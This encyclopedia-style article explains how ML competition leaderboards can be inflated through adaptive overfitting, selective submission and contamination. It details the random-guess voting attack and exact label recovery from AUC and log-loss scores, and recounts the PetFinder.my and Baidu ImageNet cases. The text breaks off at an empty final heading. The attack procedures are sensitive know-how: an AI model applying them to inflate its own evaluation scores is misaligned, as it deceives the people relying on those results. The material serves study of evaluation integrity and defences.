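# Public leaderboard overfitting and score inflation in machine-learning competitions

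## How public leaderboards work and how their scores become inflated

In a machine-learning competition, entrants submit predictions based on data, such as which animal a photograph shows or how many units of a product a shop will sell. The organisers hold the right answers, and a public leaderboard ranks the entrants by score while the contest runs. The most widely used platform is Kaggle, which opened in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017. Outside contests, researchers compare models on shared test sets called benchmarks, which work in much the same way and sometimes stay in use for a decade or more.

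An entrant who can resubmit after seeing each score may climb the leaderboard without building a better model. Theorists have proved that this can leave scores very far from a model's true performance, and people deliberately attacking leaderboards have produced such gaps. Studies of ordinary competitors have mostly found little of this inflation. Both findings can be right, and understanding how requires knowing what information a leaderboard reveals and when.

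### A contest from start to finish

The organisers publish a training set with labels (the right answers) and a test set without them. Entrants train a model on the first, run it on the second and upload its predictions, which the platform's server compares with the hidden labels. On Kaggle, the organisers divide the test set into two parts without revealing which examples are in which, and the server scores each part separately. The public score, from one part, appears on the leaderboard immediately, while the private score, from the other, stays secret until the deadline and decides the winner.

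A typical contest puts about 30% of the test labels in the public part, but the share ranged from 10% to 90% in the 57 large Kaggle contests that Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied in *Dynamic Tournament Design*. Prizes in those contests averaged about $30,000, and the average contest drew 894 teams and lasted 82 days. Teams made an average of 16.5 submissions, with a maximum of 665. Organisers usually split the test set at random, but *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a chapter in Packt's handbook for Kaggle entrants, notes that they split it by date in time-series forecasting contests. In some newer contests, organisers also withhold the test examples, and entrants submit code that runs on them.

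Organisers commonly cap the number of submissions and round the scores they display. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* that a cap also hurts honest entrants, who lose chances to improve their models. This is one reason for interest in schemes such as the Ladder, which shows a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. When the contest closes, many platforms let each entrant nominate a few submissions for the final ranking, as Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes for the company's own contests.

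Organisers could avoid this problem by showing no scores until the end, but they would lose the benefits of a live leaderboard. Lemus and Marshall estimate that a live leaderboard raises the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. They also ran 44 student contests, randomly choosing half to have no leaderboard. Again, they found more submissions and better top scores in the contests with a leaderboard.

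### What a score on hidden labels can guarantee

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore use the holdout method, in which they keep some data out of training and judge the model on that. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, such as 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. The population loss of a model f, L_D(f), is its average penalty over the entire source D from which the examples come, including examples that nobody has collected, so nobody can observe it directly. The empirical loss, L_S(f), is the average penalty on the n examples of a test set S. Leaderboards display this loss, often converted to accuracy. The score gap is the difference between a model's score on the reused test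 set and its score on unused data from the same source. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues define it as L_D(f) − L_S(f) in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. On Kaggle, they estimate it by subtracting the public loss from the private loss, since entrants get no feedback from the private part while they can still act on it.

Suppose someone fixes a single model before seeing any score. The test examples are then independent draws as far as that model is concerned, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, caps the probability that L_S(f) misses L_D(f) by ε or more at 2·exp(−2nε²). With 4,000 labels and a 5% risk of error, ε comes to about 2.1 percentage points. For k models, all fixed in advance, the chance that at least one of them misses is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound. Setting 2k·exp(−2nε²) equal to the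 accepted risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 4,000, k = 700 and δ = 0.05, the result is 0.036. With 95% probability, all 700 public scores are therefore within about 3.6 points of their true values. No team in Lemus and Marshall's data made as many as 700 submissions. Because k appears inside a logarithm, a hundred times as many models would widen the margin only to 4.3 points.

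Larger test sets can be used to evaluate many more models accurately. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculated how many for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 validation images. Assuming that every model has a true accuracy of 75.6%, they found that 257,397 models fixed in advance would all score within one percentage point of it, again with 95% probability. They got this figure by summing exact probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual textbook formula, doesn't take the accuracy into account and would guarantee the same result for only about 550 models. It is therefore rather conservative when nobody has adapted their models to the test set.

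Feedback breaks this argument because Hoeffding's inequality needs test examples that are independent of the model. When an entrant changes a model in response to a score, the model picks up a little information about the hidden labels, which are then used to grade it again. In the crudest version, an entrant changes one prediction and resubmits, and learns one label if the displayed accuracy moves up or down by 1/n. Submitting predictions to learn about the labels rather than to predict well is called leaderboard probing. But an entrant who merely keeps the changes that raised the score and drops the others is also using the hidden labels, more slowly and perhaps without noticing.

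The union bound now has to cover every model the entrant might have submitted had the scores come out differently, as well as the 700 actually submitted. Mania and colleagues count these possible models by noting that a score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so an entrant who follows a fixed rule could have up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models after k rounds. With that number in place of k, the formula above gives a margin of about 85 points for 4,000 labels and 700 submissions, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

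For models fixed in advance, the error grows like √(log k / n), but a simple adaptive strategy can push it to the order of √(k/n), so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof. Ignoring constants, the errors in the same example are 4 points and 42 points, respectively. These are worst-case figures, and an entrant has to use the feedback rather efficiently to get close to 42.

### Four reasons for a misleading score

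Adaptive overfitting occurs when repeated feedback from a test set shapes the models until their scores on it overstate their performance on new data. If the organisers split the test set at random, comparing public and private scores will reveal it.

Selective submission can inflate scores even without a feedback loop. Someone tests several models and publishes only the best score, which tends to be a lucky one when scores are noisy. For example, if 700 submissions guess 4,000 yes-or-no labels by coin flip, each will score about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the highest score will typically be about 52.5%. The union bound still applies, so the advantage grows slowly with the number of tries.

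Selection can inflate scores even on the private part of the test set. The organisers of one contest on the platform DrivenData said in the forum thread *Increase submissions limit* that they would use each entrant's best private score across all submissions. A participant in another DrivenData thread, *Submission, which submission do you take as a final score when competition ends?*, pointed out that under such a rule an entrant can submit the same model with its decision threshold at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and the final ranking will use whichever threshold happens to score best on the private labels.

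Contamination leaks test questions or answers through a model's training data, rather than through scores. A deliberate case occurred in a Kaggle contest for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption site, where entrants had to predict how quickly animals would find a home. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the winning team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from the web, and hidden them in its code. The team used them for only one pet in ten, to avoid a suspiciously perfect result, and won with 0.912 out of 1. Keeping the private score secret could not prevent this, because the team already had the answers. Benjamin Minixhofer, who finished sixth, discovered the cheating nine months after the contest closed, while helping the site put the winning models to use. Minixhofer calculated that the team would otherwise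 have scored 0.43 and finished around 100th.

Distribution shift, a difference in content between two data sets, can change scores even when nobody has overfitted. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes the M5 Forecasting contest, in which entrants predicted Walmart's daily sales over one 28-day period for the public score and over a later one for the private score. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. This helped in the public period, and June sales had risen in each of the five previous years, but they did not rise in June 2016. Some teams from the public top 100 fell sharply, and others that had not scaled their forecasts gained between 1,000 and 5,000 places.

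Bönisch and Losaria present this as a warning against tuning to the leaderboard, which is only partly what it shows. A multiplier that suits one month and fails in the next may have been right about the first month. More data from that month might well have confirmed it, and the score gap, strictly defined, would then have been small. Overfitting to the leaderboard can be distinguished from a change between months only where both parts of the test set have the same source, which is why Roelofs and colleagues emphasize that most Kaggle splits are random.

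Writers on overfitting do not all use the same terms. The blog post *train test split* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Benjamin Recht divides it into statistical overfitting (the chance error of any finite test set), adaptive overfitting, and contextual overfitting (where the new data differ in some way from the old). Contextual overfitting is another name for distribution shift, so the claim that a model "overfits" a benchmark could mean several things, only some of which involve misuse of the test set.

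### What a high public rank is worth

On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, the public rank is final and has commercial value in itself. In Kaggle-style contests, the private score determines who wins the money. A high public rank is still a good sign for an honest entrant, since the winner had finished in the public top three in about 79% of the contests Lemus and Marshall studied. An inflated public rank brings visibility until the private scores come out, and then it loses its value. That period lasts 82 days in an average contest and lasted two years in the Heritage Health Prize.

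Reputation matters to people on Kaggle. The platform awards titles such as Expert and Grandmaster, and Vice reports that the software company H2O.ai advertised the Grandmasters on its staff. Kaggle banned one of them, Pavel Pleskov, for life as the apparent leader of the PetFinder.my fraud, and Pleskov lost both the title and the job. Pleskov wrote afterwards that "it was never about the money but rather about the Kaggle points" and the wish to be ranked first. The founder of PetFinder.my, however, thought the team had acted solely for financial gain, and the top prize was $10,000. The case is evidence that some people will cheat for standing, but it is only indirect evidence about the public leaderboard because it concerns the final ranking.

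The literature offers mostly conjecture about why entrants would target the public rank itself. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, suggests that some hack the leaderboard for a "fake temporary honor" or to disturb the contest. Chaibub Neto and colleagues add that an entrant might overfit it on purpose to discourage rivals from making a final submission, or might work out the hidden public labels to get more training data. The extra data would be worth money, because a model trained on it may also do better on the private part. Neither paper gives an example of anyone acting on these motives, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues say that most participants will not behave this way.

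Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, tested in a laboratory whether a high leading score discourages competitors. Subjects paid for random draws, and the highest draw at the end won a prize. As the leading score rose, both leaders and followers became less willing to pay for another draw. All subjects drew from the same distribution, though, and the score they saw was genuine and counted toward the prize.

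Kaggle entrants differ widely in skill and know that a public score may not hold up in the final ranking. Lemus and Marshall found that when a submission raised the top public score by at least 0.01 on a standardised scale, the number of submissions fell by about 2% immediately afterwards. But teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted roughly 5% more. A faked lead might well discourage weak entrants and encourage those with a chance of winning.

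A team that understood this would hold back its best work until shortly before the deadline. Lemus and Marshall found no sign of that, since large jumps in the top score occurred at a steady rate over the last three quarters of the contest. They say the teams may not have been thinking strategically, or may not have known that a submission would take the lead until its score came back.

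## Climbing a leaderboard without a model

An entrant can reach a high public score without training a model or even opening the data. One way is to submit random guesses and combine the higher-scoring ones by a vote. Another is to choose predicted probabilities that let the entrant work out the labels from the score. Both are forms of leaderboard probing and need only the scores that the leaderboard reports.

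### Voting with random guesses

Moritz Hardt described the voting attack in 2015 and called it "wacky boosting". Boosting is a standard technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one, and here the weak predictors are coin flips. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the procedure for a contest with yes-or-no labels, where the score is the share of wrong answers:

1. Submit k lists of labels, filling in each list by flipping coins.
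2. Keep the lists with a public error of 1/2 or less and discard the rest.
3. For each test example, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

The size of the inflation follows from a short calculation. A list of coin flips gets each label right with probability 1/2, so its accuracy on n public labels centres on 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). About half the lists land above 1/2 by luck, and the upper half of a bell curve lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the centre. A kept list therefore has an average public accuracy of 1/2 + b, where

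b = √(2/π) · 1/(2√n) ≈ 0.40/√n.

With 4,000 labels this comes to 50.63%, which looks like nothing.

The luck is spread evenly over the labels, however. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that if a random list has an accuracy of α, each of its entries is right with probability α. They also prove that different lists' entries for the same example are independent. Each kept list is therefore a separate vote on every public label, right with probability 1/2 + b.

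About k/2 lists survive. The expected number of right votes on any one label exceeds half the votes by b·k/2, and the standard deviation of that number is about ½√(k/2). The expected lead, in standard deviations, is

(b·k/2) / (½√(k/2)) = √(k/(πn)).

The majority is right when the right votes outnumber the wrong ones. This happens with probability Φ(√(k/(πn))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For small x, Φ(x) is close to 1/2 + x/√(2π), which gives

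public error ≈ 1/2 − 0.225·√(k/n).

With n = 4,000 and k = 700, √(k/n) is 0.418 and the public error is near 0.41. The true error is still 0.50, about 9 points higher. No score depended on the labels outside the public part, so on those labels the kept lists are still random guesses, and so is their majority vote.

Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The public error fell steadily as they added submissions, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 1/2. They prove that, with probability 2/3, the final list's public error is below 1/2 by at least a constant times √(k/n). The Ladder, a scheme they propose in the same paper, resists this attack much better.

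Voting across the 700 lists gets an accuracy of 59%, whereas the luckiest single list would typically get only 52.5%. Voting needs many lists to have this advantage, because its gain grows with √k, where k is the number of lists, while the gain from picking the luckiest list grows with √(log k). A team that made 16 submissions, roughly the Kaggle average, would gain about 1.4 points by either method, so most real teams do not submit often enough to inflate their scores much this way, even if they try.

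The attack involves little adaptation. An entrant could write all 700 random lists before the contest opens, and only submission 701 depends on earlier scores. The union bound covers the first 700, which all score close to 50%, but it fails for submission 701 because of that dependence.

Hardt was partly concerned that an analyst might follow a procedure like this without meaning to overfit. Competitors often average their models, and they may naturally choose the ones that did well on the public leaderboard. But real models mostly agree, so a vote among them changes few predictions. Two coin-flip lists disagree on about half of all labels, which gives a vote far more room to fit the public part of the test set.

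Someone trying to cheat can do better than Hardt's version. A list with 49% accuracy is as useful as one with 51%, since reversing every answer turns one into the other. Feldman and colleagues therefore use all the lists and weight each by its score. The same kind of calculation gives a public accuracy of Φ(√(k/n)), which is an error of about 0.34 in the running example. They prove that no other way of combining random lists one label at a time does better on average.

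More classes make the attack harder. Feldman and colleagues' guarantee for their attack shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of classes. They tried the attack on ImageNet, with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, and gave the attacker a real model with about 75% accuracy. The attacker can use such a model to guess only among the few most likely classes for each image. Even so, the best version inflated the score by only about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. Feldman and colleagues add that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

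### The Heritage Health Prize, reconstructed

Hardt also estimated what the attack could have done in a real contest. The Heritage Health Prize, which ran on Kaggle from April 2011 to April 2013 with a prize pool of $3 million, asked entrants to predict how long patients would spend in hospital. In Hardt's reconstruction, about 700 submissions improve the public score from 0.462311 to 0.451868 (lower is better), which would have lifted an entrant from 146th place to sixth. That many submissions is realistic, since one team in the contest made 671. The score improves by only about 2%, so the 140-place gain reflects how crowded the leaderboard was as much as the effect of the attack.

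Hardt did not have the contest's labels for this exercise, so he modelled them in a notebook called *The Leaderboard Problem*. The test set had 70,943 patients, about 30% of them in the public part, and Kaggle had published benchmark scores for predicting zero days for everybody and for the best constant prediction. His model assumes that most patients stay out of hospital and that the logarithm of the other patients' stays is spread evenly over some range. He used the two benchmark scores to set the share of patients in hospital and the length of the range.

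This step mistakenly treats the all-zeros score, 0.522226, as an average squared error, when the contest score is the square root of that average. The correct average is 0.522226 squared, or about 0.273. With the notebook's figure, 9% of the simulated patients go to hospital, for up to 61 days, while with the corrected figure, 18% go, for less than 8 days. Predicting zero for everybody would score about 0.72 on the notebook's labels, well above the published 0.52.

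The choice of starting point probably matters more. Scores in this contest were far better than guesswork, so coin flips alone would not have come close to the top. The attack instead mixes two decent submissions, using a coin flip to choose between their predictions for each patient. It keeps the mixtures that beat the average of the two original scores, then takes a vote among them. The notebook creates the two submissions by adding random amounts between 0 and 1.15 to the simulated true answers, so their errors are independent and the attack has many differing predictions to combine. Two models that one team trained on the same data would tend to be wrong about the same patients, and according to the notebook, the gain is small when the submissions are too similar. Sixth place is best read as a demonstration that the attack can matter at this scale, not as an estimate of where a particular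 entrant would have finished.

Reaching first place took far more submissions; the notebook's routine runs the attack in five rounds of 500. The attack would not have helped win the prize money, because on the private labels the final submission is still a coin-flip mixture of the two original ones, and its private score would have stayed near 0.462.

### Labels that a ranking score gives away

The voting attack never establishes any single label for certain, but Jacob Whitehill has shown that some scores can reveal labels with certainty. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) studies the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular measure for yes-or-no problems. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking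 scores 1.

In Whitehill's smallest example, a contestant gives four test examples the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the reported AUC is 0.75, only one set of labels fits, with the first and third examples positive and the others negative. Those labels form four positive-negative pairs, and the contestant has ordered all of them correctly except the first and second examples. The contestant would have learned less from a perfect AUC of 1, since three different sets of labels produce it.

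The method extends to larger test sets if the contestant already has a very good model and knows exactly how many examples are positive. With 45 negatives and 55 positives, there are 2,475 positive-negative pairs, so an AUC of 0.985 means that about 37 pairs are in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked examples were positive, at least 38 negatives would rank above it, which is more wrong pairs than the score allows. All seven must therefore be negative, and by the same reasoning the 17 highest-ranked examples must be positive.

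Whitehill argues that even a contestant whose AUC is 0.985 can use 24 deduced labels as training data, which is especially helpful if the test examples come from a somewhat different population, such as photographs of different people. Several contestants with good but dissimilar models could also pool the labels they had each deduced.

For the rest of the labels, Whitehill suggests listing every pattern that fits the reported AUC and averaging over them, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. In simulations with 16 examples, this gave small but worthwhile gains. The method does not scale up because, as Whitehill proves, the number of fitting patterns grows exponentially with the size of the test set. For an AUC of 0.9 on 4,000 examples, there are at least 10^79. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) shows how to count the patterns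 exactly and finds that the number can fall for a while as the test set grows. An attacker might therefore get lucky with a particular combination of size and score, but could not rely on it.

### Reading labels from the log-loss

Log-loss is much easier to exploit. Contests use it when entrants submit probabilities, and it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the entrant gave to the right answer. Each example adds its own term to this average, so an attacker can choose probabilities that give every possible set of labels a different score.

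For example, with three yes-or-no labels, an attacker could submit 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6 as the probabilities of "yes", which correspond to odds of 2, 3 and 5 to 1. If the first label is yes, the submission gave the right answer a probability of 2/3, and if it is no, 1/3. For the second label the probability is 3/4 or 1/4, and for the third it is 5/6 or 1/6. The probabilities of the three right answers multiply to P/72, where P is the product of the odds for the labels that are yes, or 1 if there are none. The log-loss is therefore ln(72/P)/3.

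| Labels (1 = yes) | P | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.42556 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.19451 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.05935 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.88908 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 0.82830 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 10 | 0.65803 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 15 | 0.52287 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 0.29182 |

All eight scores differ. An attacker who sees 0.65803 computes 72·exp(−3 × 0.65803) = 10, factors it into 2 × 5, and knows that the first and third labels are yes. The scores would still differ even if the leaderboard rounded them to one decimal place. With plain accuracy, the same submission could produce only four different scores, for zero, one, two or three right answers.

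The trick works because 2, 3 and 5 are primes, and every whole number has only one prime factorisation. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to prove that one submission can reveal every label in a test set of any size, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The proof uses a different prime for each example, and powers of the primes extend it to more than two classes.

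Real computers carry about 16 digits, so the attack has to recover labels in batches. In Aggarwal and colleagues' simulations, a single submission always recovered every label in batches of up to 10, but never in batches of more than 47. To isolate one batch in a large test set, the attacker assigns a probability of 1/2 to every example outside it. Each of those examples adds ln 2 to the total whatever its label is, so the attacker can subtract their contribution. Aggarwal and colleagues used this method to recover all 25,000 labels of a set of film reviews from 5,000 scores, without reading the reviews. The calculations took about 53 milliseconds, though collecting 5,000 scores from a real contest would take longer.

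### A perfect score in a cancer-screening contest

Whitehill had already tried the idea on a live contest. In May and June 2017, Intel and the medical-device company MobileODT ran a Kaggle contest on screening for cervical cancer. Entrants had to sort scans of the cervix into three categories to help doctors choose a treatment. During the first stage, the leaderboard showed the log-loss on all 512 test images, and each entrant could submit five times a day.

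Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, describes an attack that worked out labels in batches. Each submission contained the labels already worked out, a small batch under test, and a probability of 1/3 for each category on all the remaining images. The first two submissions tested one label each, to check that the code worked. The next 30 tested four labels each, and the rest tested six.

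A batch of six images with three categories has 3^6 = 729 possible sets of labels. Whitehill wrote a program that searched at random for probabilities that would give each set a clearly different loss. After each submission, the program compared the score with all 729 losses. For batches of seven, with 2,187 possible sets, the search never found probabilities that spread the losses widely enough. Kaggle does not accept probabilities of exactly zero. Whitehill proves that this kind of limit caps the batch size, because all the losses must fit within a fixed range while the number of label sets grows with the batch.

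After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000, which ranked fourth among 848 contestants, without training a classifier or downloading the images. Several other contestants also had a perfect score. Whitehill could not tell whether they had cheated, but a loss of exactly zero is hard to reach honestly on a medical problem, since it requires predicting every label correctly with complete confidence.

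The second stage had a larger test set, but the organisers included the 512 old images in it and kept using only those images for the live leaderboard. Whitehill therefore kept a perfect public score until the contest ended. The final ranking, which decided the $100,000 in prizes, used the whole set. Whitehill's submission still gave every category a probability of 1/3 on the new images, so it dropped to 225th.

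Despite the steep fall, 225th of 848 is a high rank for an entry with no model behind it. The old images made up a quarter of the final test set, and Whitehill had all of them right. The final log-loss must have been about three quarters of ln 3, or 0.82, whereas an entry of pure 1/3s would have scored 1.10. Some of the 623 contestants below Whitehill may have stopped competing after the first stage, and others may have been overconfident, which log-loss penalises heavily. But part of the inflation carried over into the final ranking, because the organisers graded entrants partly on labels that the leaderboard had already exposed. Whitehill advises basing the final ranking only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score.

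### Leaderboards that score a hidden subset

Most leaderboards compute the public score on only part of the test set, without revealing which part. This makes no difference to the voting attack, because each random list labels every example, and choosing lists by their public scores favours correct labels only on the scored examples.

Whitehill also showed how to read labels from the log-loss in the harder case where the leaderboard scores only an unknown part of the test set. The attacker first assigns a probability of 1/3 to each category for every example except one. If the score differs from ln 3, that example is public, and the size of the difference indicates roughly how many public examples there are. The attacker then tests batches as before, allowing for examples that aren't scored. Those examples have no effect on the result, so the attack also reveals which examples are public.

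Whitehill simulated this with 2,048 examples, 512 of which counted toward the score, and varied the number of decimal places in the reported score. The attacker tested four examples at a time. Random guessing would have got 33% of the labels right.

| Decimal places reported | Public labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

### Why rounding is a weak defence

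Kaggle usually rounds scores to about five decimal places, which has no effect on the voting attack. Accuracy on 4,000 labels moves in steps of 0.00025, so five decimal places show every step. The attacker only needs to know whether each random list scored better or worse than 1/2, and a typical list misses 1/2 by about 0.008. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for 4,000 labels. Rounding to five places stays within that margin for any test set of up to 10 billion labels. Blum and Hardt also ran the attack with scores rounded to the nearest 0.016, and the public error still fell below the error on the unused labels.

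An organiser could round scores more coarsely. If the leaderboard showed only tenths, practically every random list would score 0.5, and the simple version of the attack would have nothing to select on. But honest entrants would lose their feedback too. Whitehill notes that first and second place in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, differed by only 0.0003 AUC. Rounding coarse enough to hide chance differences between random lists would have left those two teams, and probably many others, tied.

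Rounding is more effective against attacks on the log-loss, as Whitehill's simulation shows, but an attacker can offset much of the effect with smaller batches or more extreme probabilities. Random noise has a similar effect. When Aggarwal and colleagues added errors of up to 0.01 to the score, they could still recover 12 labels without a mistake from one submission. With errors of up to 1, they could recover six. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) likewise finds that an attacker recovers fewer labels per submission as the noise grows. Both experiments used scoring functions without the limits that contest platforms put on extreme probabilities, so a real attacker would do worse. Still, noise and rounding mainly raise the number of submissions that an attack needs.

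### What carries over to the private score

The voting attack does not improve the score on private labels. An exact attack does not improve it directly either, unless the organisers reuse the exposed labels, as they did in the cervical-cancer contest. But an exact attack also gives the attacker extra training data. That contest provided 1,821 training images, so adding the 512 recovered labels would have enlarged the training set by 28%. Organisers could not detect this from the private score, because the resulting model might really be better, even though the entrant got the data unfairly.

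Code contests, which keep the test examples hidden, prevent some of these methods. According to Packt's handbook, Kaggle introduced them to stop entrants from scrutinising the test data, and DrivenData says it requires code partly to prevent hand-labelling. Even if entrants work out the labels of hidden test images, they cannot add those images to the training set in the ordinary way.

Hiding the test examples does not stop these attacks, because they rely on scores. Feldman and colleagues point out that attacks which treat each label separately are easy to carry out without access to the test examples. A submitted program could turn each example's identification number into a random-looking answer, and a later program could reproduce all the earlier answers and combine them by vote. The organisers would have the code, and anyone who read it would find it very odd that the program ignores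 its input. How much that deters people depends on whether anyone reads the code. In the PetFinder.my contest, the winning team's code contained the stolen answers, and nobody noticed for nine months.

A second stage with new test data is a stronger remedy. In a two-stage contest, such as the Nature Conservancy's on identifying fish, the organisers release a new test set when the second stage begins, and entrants normally need a first-stage submission to take part. Anything entrants learned about the old labels is then useful only as training data. The cervical-cancer contest also had two stages, but it lost part of this benefit because it kept the old images in the second stage. Its live leaderboard did not benefit at all, because it still scored the images whose labels Whitehill already had.

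A daily cap on submissions slows all of these attacks, some much more than others. At five submissions a day, Whitehill's 98 rounds take 20 days. The voting attack's 700 random lists take 140 days, which is longer than most Kaggle contests last. The average contest lasts 82 days, so the same cap allows 410 submissions and about 7 points of inflation on 4,000 public labels. These figures assume one account per entrant. Whitehill warned in 2015 that a contestant could register several accounts to get around the daily limit and tune a model on the test set, and said somebody had already done it.

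## Baidu's extra submissions to the ImageNet test server in 2015

Between November 2014 and May 2015, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to get around the ImageNet test server's limit of two submissions a week, submitting at least 200 times. It then reported the lowest error rate to date. Its lead over Google was small enough for an inflated score to matter, although picking the luckiest result probably explains only a minor part of that lead.

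### A record set between contests

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a dataset of 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, whose labels the organisers withheld. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of images whose correct category was not among a program's five best guesses.

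In January 2015, Baidu's team claimed an error of 5.98%, which beat the 6.66% of Google's winning entry in the 2014 contest. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) reports that both Microsoft and Google had overtaken Baidu by mid-February. Microsoft's error was 4.94% (He, Zhang and colleagues, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, 2015), and Google's was 4.82%. On 12 May, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) claimed 4.58%, from an average of six models, in a revised version of *Deep Image*. That put them ahead of Google by 0.24 percentage points, or 240 of the 100,000 test images.

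No ImageNet contest was running when Baidu made its submissions. ImageNet's news page shows that the organisers opened the test server on 18 August 2014, the day they released that year's results, and researchers could then use it to score new models for their papers. The next contest, which Microsoft won, did not accept submissions until November 2015. No prize depended on Baidu's submissions, and no private score would later correct the published one. The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* (2015) wrongly describes Baidu's result as a victory that the organisers cancelled, and it also swaps the two rivals' figures.

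The record was useful publicity for Baidu. On the day the revised paper appeared, its first author, Ren Wu, told an industry conference in California that Baidu was "now leading the race in computer intelligence", according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu supercomputer beats Google and Microsoft in image recognition test*. The conference had used the January result to help advertise his talk. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, suggested in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) that Baidu wanted to show that its expensive new supercomputer worked. VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge* (2015) points to recruitment, since Baidu was competing with Google, Facebook and Microsoft for the same specialists.

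### What the organisers found, and Baidu's response

The organisers published their account on 2 June (ImageNet, 2015). Baidu's team made its submissions between 28 November and 13 May, including more than 40 in five days in March. The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, two days after Wu's talk. On 22 May they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's, and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months, a request that most reports called a ban.

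The organisers refused the comparison for two reasons. They said selective submission can bring "a small but potentially significant advantage". A team can also use the test results to decide what to work on next, a choice it should base only on the training and validation images. The organisers also worried that anything Baidu later built on these results would have the same advantage.

Wu apologised for what he called a mistake. In a note in the paper, the authors put the total at over 200 submissions and said that the team was working with the organisers to review the results. The organisers said in a statement that they could not help any team review results because they had to stay neutral. The authors later withdrew the paper.

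The following week Baidu announced that it had fired a team leader who had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Baidu did not name the leader, but VentureBeat confirmed in *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules in image recognition* that it was Wu.

### How much luck the extra submissions could buy

A system with an error rate of 4.58% gets 4,580 of the 100,000 test images wrong. By chance, that number would vary from one test set to another with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.0458 × 0.9542), or about 66 images (0.07 percentage points). Suppose Baidu had submitted 200 equally good systems whose errors were independent. The luckiest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.75 standard deviations from the mean, so the best-scoring system would have made about 182 fewer errors than expected, lowering its measured error rate by 0.18 percentage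 points.

This is three quarters of the lead over Google, but a team could have gained most of it within the rules. Two submissions a week over the same 24 weeks come to 48, and publishing the luckiest of 48 results gains about 148 images. Google and Microsoft could have done the same. The roughly 150 extra submissions therefore added about 34 images, a seventh of the lead.

Even that estimate is too high, because variants of one system mostly fail on the same photographs. If the test set happens to contain unusually few hard photographs, all the variants gain together, so none stands out. Picking the best-scoring variant takes advantage only of the images on which the variants disagree. If ρ is the correlation between two variants' errors, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For two systems that share 90% of their errors, ρ is just under 0.9 and the multiplier is about 0.32.

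| Expected gain in percentage points | Luckiest of 48 | Luckiest of 200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.148 | 0.182 | 0.034 |
| 90% of errors shared | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.011 |

The 200 submissions also varied in quality. Baidu's error fell by 1.4 points between January and May, so the early systems had no realistic chance of setting the record, even with luck. That fall, equal to 1,400 images, is also far too large for this kind of luck to explain. Microsoft had improved by even more, from 8.06% in the 2014 contest to 4.94% in February 2015, so large genuine gains were quite normal at the time.

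### What tuning could add

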